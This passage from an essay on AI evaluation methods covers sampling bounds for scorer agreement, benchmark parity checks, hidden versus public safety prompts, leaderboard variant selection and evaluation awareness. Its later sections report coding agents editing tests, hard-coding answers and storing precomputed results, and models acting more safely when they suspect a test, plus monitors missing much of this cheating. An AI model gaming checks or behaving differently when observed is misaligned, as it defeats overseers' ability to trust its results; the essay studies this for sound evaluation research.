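To preserve this kind of evidence, Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each result. The card contains the full record of the runs, the reporting rule, and a list of what the rule leaves out. They acknowledge that this would not stop anyone from choosing a flattering measure. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for evaluation results, with software to convert existing files. Evaluators who wanted to exchange recorded fixtures would need a similar format for transcripts, so that their scorers could read each other's files.

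### How many fixtures are enough

Suppose two scorers disagree on a proportion *p* of all replies. If an evaluator draws *n* replies at random, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest disagreement rate that is still reasonably compatible with perfect agreement in the sample:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If two scorers agree on all 300 randomly drawn replies, the evaluators can say with 95 per cent confidence that the scorers disagree on no more than about 1 per cent of the pool from which the replies were drawn. If two scorers disagree on 1 per cent of a batch and their results are reported under the same rule, their published figures for that batch can differ by at most one percentage point.

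Frequent disagreements take far fewer replies to detect. Evaluators A and B disagreed on 20 of the 100 replies about the neighbour's door. If they disagreed at the same rate across a large pool of such replies, a random sample of 14 would include at least one disagreement about 96 per cent of the time.

Hand-picked fixtures give no such bound, however many there are. Two scorers could agree on 300 plain refusals and disagree on every mixed reply. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If one run in 1,000 crashes, an evaluator would need about 3,000 random runs to be 95 per cent sure of including a crash, whereas a programmer could write the three-run fixture in a few minutes. A good suite would include both kinds and label each fixture with how it was chosen, so that nobody calculates a bound from the hand-picked ones.

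Even a random sample provides little information about small groups within it. If 5 per cent of replies are mixed, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Perfect agreement on those 15 is still compatible with disagreement on up to 18 per cent of mixed replies. Evaluators who care most about such replies should sample more of them and calculate a separate bound for them.

The replies must also be independent. If they were, the 1,080 matching results in AGIBenchmark would limit disagreement to 0.3 per cent of future episodes. But the results come from only 24 tasks, and a fault in the scoring of one task could affect many of its 45 or so episodes. If the tasks are the real units, the limit is about 12 per cent of tasks. Strictly, there is no limit, because Zhu and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves instead of drawing them at random from a larger set.

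A bound on disagreement between scorers also applies only to the kind of replies in the pool. A new model may refuse in ways that no earlier model did, so evaluators would have to draw a fresh sample for it. The bound does not cover errors that both scorers share.

### Fixed rules, judges and live runs

Different parts of an evaluation call for different kinds of test.

| Part of the evaluation | What the suite stores | Condition for passing |
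|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | An input and one correct result | Exact match |
| Judges | Replies with agreed verdicts | Agreement above a pass mark |
| Live agent runs | Tasks, settings and earlier scores | Difference in average scores within a set margin |

Fixed rules include those for constructing a prompt, extracting an answer and handling crashes. A harness should pass every fixture that tests these rules, and a single failure is worth investigating. The Praxa tests and the three-run batch are in this category.

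A judge will rarely match people on every reply, so its evaluators need a pass mark and enough fixtures to make it meaningful. If they require 95 per cent agreement, a judge whose true agreement rate is 90 per cent would still have about a 22 per cent chance of passing a test of 40 random replies. With 400 replies, its chance would be well below 1 per cent. If most of the fixtures are plain refusals, the evaluators should also report kappa. They should repeat the test whenever the company behind the judge updates the model.

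Live agent runs vary, so evaluators must run the same tasks several times in each harness and compare the scores, which takes far more resources than checking stored files. It makes sense to do this last, after tests on stored files have eliminated faults in the fixed rules and the judge.

### Parity checks for copied benchmarks

Programmers already make such comparisons when they move a benchmark from one harness to another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors adapted more than 80 benchmarks for Harbor, a software library that runs agents in isolated environments. For each benchmark, they first run its reference solutions. Then they run the same agent, model and settings in the original harness and in Harbor, normally three times each. The adapted benchmark passes if the two average scores agree within a margin consistent with their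 standard errors.

The contributors had good reason to be careful, because they routinely found both reference solutions that failed the benchmark's own tests and published scores that came from code other than the public version. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that the maintainers of Inspect Evals have had a related problem, in that incomplete documentation of the original code makes results hard to reproduce.

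Three runs on each side can reveal a large fault but can miss a moderate one. Suppose the original harness scores 48, 50 and 52, and the copy scores 45, 47 and 49. The averages differ by 3 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 7.5. The difference is not statistically significant, so a lenient reviewer could pass the copy even though it might score more than 7 points too low. Noisier runs would make passing even easier.

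Evaluators can avoid this by choosing an acceptable difference in advance, say 3 points, and requiring the whole confidence interval to fall within it. The copy in this example would fail until further runs had narrowed the interval. This is stricter and more expensive, but collecting too little data shouldn't make a test of agreement easier to pass.

Harbor's checks for a few benchmarks are also indirect, because contributors compared the original with an earlier copy and that copy with the new one. Two differences of 2 points in the same direction would add up to 4, even if each comparison passed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the two comparisons also used different agents or models.

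Equal averages can hide broken tasks too. When Shi and colleagues had people inspect the hardest tasks, they found four from the GAIA2 benchmark in which Harbor's version never triggered the events the scorer was waiting for. As a result, every agent timed out, whatever it did. Contributors are supposed to run a parity check on every copied benchmark, so the check presumably missed this fault. If agents rarely solve those tasks in the original benchmark either, breaking them barely changes the average. Comparing results task by task and checking the logs for errors would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

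### Checking the company that hosts the model

Epoch AI found that an open model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the 128 office tasks on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B through three hosts, all at the same stated numerical precision.

| Host | Score | Limit found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 26.1 | Four images per request |
| CoreWeave | 62.3 | Replies stopped at 32,768 tokens |
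| Unnamed provider | 68.3 | None in the checks |

The benchmark includes requests with 13 images, which DeepInfra refused. CoreWeave advertised replies of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at an eighth of that length. The researchers found both limits only after the scored runs. They ran the benchmark once per host, so part of the difference may be chance, especially between the last two. They do not name the third provider because its terms forbid benchmarking.

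They have since turned what they learned into ten checks that a host must pass before it receives any real task. Some use invented requests to test whether the host accepts all 13 images, whether the model can pick the right tool from a list of 25 and continue after the tool replies, and whether a long answer arrives complete. Others cover the host's identity, usage records and data retention rules. If a host fails, they don't score the model on it, because a refused request doesn't show what the model could have done.

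AI evaluators could share checks like these more easily than verdicts on harm, because they would have little to disagree about when a host rejects a picture. The checks would not catch everything. The Z.AI system passed all ten but then wrapped its JSON in prose during the real tasks, and Stenstrom and colleagues plan to add a check for that. Evaluators might find subtler faults, such as a host's tool-calling software occasionally corrupting a request, only by sending many identical tasks to the host and to the model's developer and comparing their success rates.

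## Public safety prompts, hidden prompts and overfitting

Developers can train a model on public prompts, and evaluators can tune a scorer to public fixtures. Even if the items are secret, a model may recognise a test and behave better than in ordinary use.

Training on public questions can make a score meaningless. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

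### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

MLCommons tries to prevent overfitting by keeping two sets of prompts for its chatbot safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which has 24,000 English prompts in 12 categories such as violent crime and privacy. MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set, each of 12,000 prompts, at random from one pool. Developers use the practice set to look for problems. MLCommons has published a tenth of that set and provides the rest on request. It grades systems on the official set, which it keeps secret, and holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into that set.

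Because the split is random, a model that has seen neither set should do about equally well on both. If a model gives unsafe replies to 10 per cent of prompts, each score has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.39 points. A practice score more than about 0.8 points better than the official score would therefore be evidence of overfitting. MLCommons could publish this gap for every system it grades. Ghosh and colleagues don't give a measured gap because they left all results out of their report in case MLCommons had to correct them later.

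A model could score the same on the practice and official prompts even if its developer had trained it for the test. MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of a single seed, and a random split can put variants of the same seed in both sets. Training on the practice prompts would then also raise the model's score on the official ones, without making it safer on other kinds of request. A gap between the two scores could also come from the judge, which MLCommons tuned on replies to practice prompts and which may be more accurate on those.

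MLCommons protects its benchmark with both rules and secrecy. Developers may not tune a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, and MLCommons can permanently ban a system for breaking its rules. It also keeps the details of the judge secret so that nobody can get a perfect score by using the judge to filter a model's replies. However, MLCommons lists as a possible weakness that it has not added canaries to the prompts, which are markers that help show later whether a model has trained on a text.

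A model can also overfit to a style of attack. In MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons, including judge errors and refusals triggered by a jailbreak's format rather than the request inside it. An evaluator could check the second explanation by putting harmless requests into the same formats.

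### Old prompts and new ones

Another way to look for overfitting is to write new prompts and see whether models keep their ranking. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) did this with 24 models in *SSP-Bench*. They compared the models' rankings on aiXamine, a leaderboard with fixed tests that they had helped build, with their rankings on newly generated prompts.

For the safety part, a language model wrote harmful requests based on documented AI incidents. Automatic checks removed requests that were off topic or poorly written. Three small models answered the remaining requests, and the model that wrote them used the results to adjust the difficulty. Finally, the software selected prompts that were difficult, varied and unlike the old ones, giving the most weight to prompts on which models disagreed.

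The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For safety, tau was −0.016, so the fixed tests predicted which of two models would do better on new prompts about as well as a coin toss. Some of the differences between the rankings were large.

| Model | Safe on fixed tests | Safe on new prompts |
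|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 99.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

Deniz and colleagues found that this result came from the mix of tests in the fixed safety score, not from memorised prompts. The score averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two of whether its text contains harmful language. A model that refuses often may do well on the first kind and gain nothing on the second. With the seven refusal tests alone, tau rose to 0.670, which means about 84 per cent of pairs kept their order. If developers had trained heavily on the old refusal prompts, scores on those tests should have been poor predictors of scores on the new ones.

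A second leaderboard, HELM Safety, gives this explanation less support. On the ten models it shared with the new benchmark, its full average predicted the new ranking slightly better (tau = 0.600) than its refusal tests alone did (tau = 0.511). With only ten models, however, that difference comes from the order of just two pairs of models.

The researchers selected the new prompts partly for their difficulty, so the lower scores do not measure memorisation either. To isolate memorisation, they would need to compare the old prompts with new ones of equal difficulty. In a separate test of factual accuracy, the top four models ranked in the same order on the old and new questions.

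### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Developers can also gain an advantage when nobody knows the questions in advance. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now run by LMArena, visitors type their own prompts and vote between two anonymous replies. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private model variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta did not have to publish their scores. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

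Choosing the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward. If model variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of σ, the highest score will on average exceed the true value by about 0.56σ for two variants and 2σ for 27. The Cohere team submitted the same model twice under different names and got 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a σ of about 11. The highest score among 27 identical models would then be about 20 points too high on average.

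Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. It also says that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margins of error, and that any developer could test several variants under a policy published in March 2024. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

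Private variants usually differ, and a developer who releases the one voters prefer keeps that advantage, though LMArena is right that gains due to chance fade. For example, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena regards voters' preferences between variants as useful feedback that helps developers find their best model. Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first response because it did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all the scores but one.

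The same paper measured the effect of training on prompts like those in a test. Increasing Arena data from none to 70 per cent of a model's training mixture raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not show a similar gain with human voters. The result is still good evidence about benchmarks of that kind, which include most automated safety tests.

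A hidden safety set therefore needs a limit on submissions. With AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts and an unsafe rate of 10 per cent, the best-scoring of 27 equally safe variants would look only about half a percentage point safer than it was. With 264 prompts, the number of seeds in the jailbreak benchmark, the error could reach 3.7 percentage points.

### Scorers written to pass their fixtures

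The best evidence on how a scorer might overfit to public fixtures comes from coding agents, which evaluators could use to write their scorers.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tests that contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed had cheated. When the researchers altered one expected result in each task, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of tasks in real software projects but only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote special cases, such as a line that returns "false" when the input is 7.

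These are 2025 models, and their cheating rates depended heavily on the conditions. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent. In the software projects, letting the agent stop and report a faulty task cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Roast's comments for disputed tests give compiler authors a similar option, and evaluators who let an agent write their scorer should provide one too.

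The maintainers of a fixture set could use the same method by including a few verdicts that plainly contradict the scoring rule. A scorer that reproduces all of these wrong verdicts was probably fitted to the answers. The maintainers would have to exclude these items from the published score and correct them afterwards, or honest evaluators might change their scorers to match the errors.

Agents can also overfit without breaking any rule. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 larger programming tasks, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined them. Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests. One database program passed all of them but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records could not find columns that its code for joining tables had added. The researchers call the whole gap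 between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking". That term is too strong, because combined features are harder to get right and the researchers found deliberate exploits to be rare.

In the clearest exploit, which involved a C compiler, the agent stored precomputed results for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search software kept the table because its visible score was higher. An evaluator that automatically keeps whichever scorer passes the most fixtures could likewise choose a memorised table over a working scorer.

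A suite can also lead honest developers to neglect whatever it omits. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another C compiler under human supervision, using a public suite of more than 900 valid programs. The compiler passed that entire suite and 83.3 per cent of *SpecBench*'s 299 hidden tests. But 150 of the hidden tests came from the public suite, so it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66 per cent. In most of its failures, it compiled an invalid program instead of reporting an error. A scorer developed only on complete replies could similarly score an empty reply instead of reporting an error.

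When the researchers added visible tests of combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores narrowed from 35 to 9 points on the database task but widened by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Models that suspect a test

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of safety in chat and robot control, looked for such remarks in hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible. Models made them in 19 per cent of single-reply episodes and 6 per cent of episodes where they controlled a robot step by step. Most cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it didn't.

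If suspicion causes the safer behaviour, a benchmark will understate the risk in ordinary use. A model with those rates that suspected a test a third of the time would have an unsafe rate of 34 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without suspicion. But suspicion may not be the cause, since an obviously dangerous task could both look like a test and prompt a refusal. In one episode, the model considered that refusing might be correct, decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall.

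Experiments that change a model's reasoning have also produced conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. In a third study, researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning a test, so evaluators cannot detect this effect by reading the models' reasoning.

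Asking a model whether a prompt is a test is not a reliable check either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the model's answer to this separate question does not show what it recognised while responding to the prompt.

Evaluators can report unsafe rates separately for runs in which the model says it suspects a test and runs in which it doesn't, provided the developer lets them see the model's reasoning. They would need to agree on what counts as suspicion. The classifier instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguish a model that thinks about its own safety guidelines from one that says the user is testing it. Evaluator fixtures could include examples of both.

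Fixtures cannot correct the model's behaviour, because they contain replies it has already given. Two evaluators who use the same recognisable prompts may report the same misleadingly low rate of unsafe behaviour.

### The cost of each remedy

Hidden prompts become less secret each time an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the prompts there and the developer could store them. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what a benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, the American university entrance test. The experiment with invented documents suggests that even a published design could influence a model trained on it. That risk is probably worth taking, because readers can't judge what a benchmark's score means if its design is secret.

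Hidden fixtures for scorers are easier to protect. The holder can send an evaluator the recorded replies without the expected verdicts, collect the scorer's answers and return only a total. If the holder said which answers were wrong, the evaluator could work out every yes-or-no verdict after one attempt. But an evaluator that sees only a total cannot find its mistakes, so it also needs a public set for development. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

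Rotating prompts limits the damage from a leak but makes it harder to compare results over time. If a model's unsafe rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent after a third of the prompts change, the model may have improved or the new prompts may be easier. Rerunning the old model on the new set would settle this, if the old model is still available. Relative grading partly corrects for harder or easier prompts, but MLCommons expects its reference system to become safer over time, so a grade of "Good" may not mean the same thing in two versions.

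Freshly generated prompts are hard to memorise, but two evaluators who generate their own will not get identical rankings. When Deniz and colleagues repeated their whole process, about 97 per cent of model pairs kept their order on safety and 87 per cent on factual accuracy. For factual accuracy, the evaluators would disagree on about one pair in eight. They could avoid this by generating one set together and keeping it secret until both had finished. Someone also has to check the prompts, because two human annotators and the automatic label all agreed on 93.5 per cent of 200 sampled safety prompts, which leaves 13 in doubt.

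Auditing a scorer's code can reveal stored answers that a pass rate would not. *TestJack* (2026) lists warning signs, such as expected results copied into a program, branches for exact test inputs, and code that checks whether a test is running. It recommends changing a suspicious input slightly and rerunning the program. For the reply about door locks, an auditor could change the neighbour's house to a garden shed and see whether the verdict stays the same.

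Such audits take time and require access to the code, which a commercial evaluator may not want to give. Automated audits also miss a lot of cheating. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on short puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent in real software projects.

### Who holds the hidden questions

A hidden set protects a comparison only if none of the competitors can see it. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. In January 2025, the month after OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, many of its contributors and users learned that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about the arrangement. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on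 the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a smaller set whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to take its word for that, and rival developers did not have the same access. A developer can use a benchmark's answers without training on them, for example to decide which version of a model to release. As with Java's test kit, anyone relying on the results needed to know who owned the test and on what terms.

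Hiding prompts also makes errors in them harder to find. According to *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, an audit by Epoch AI in June 2026 corrected mistakes in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's questions. If the questions had been public, developers and users could have reported many of these mistakes earlier, as programmers did with Acid3 and Test262.

Evaluators could reduce their dependence on any single holder of the hidden fixtures by splitting them up. For example, three organisations could each write a third of the fixtures and keep the verdicts from the other two, so that none of them would know more than a third of the answers. If a scorer did much better on its owner's fixtures than on the rest, either it would have overfitted or the organisations would disagree about the scoring rule. They could then share the disputed items to find out which.
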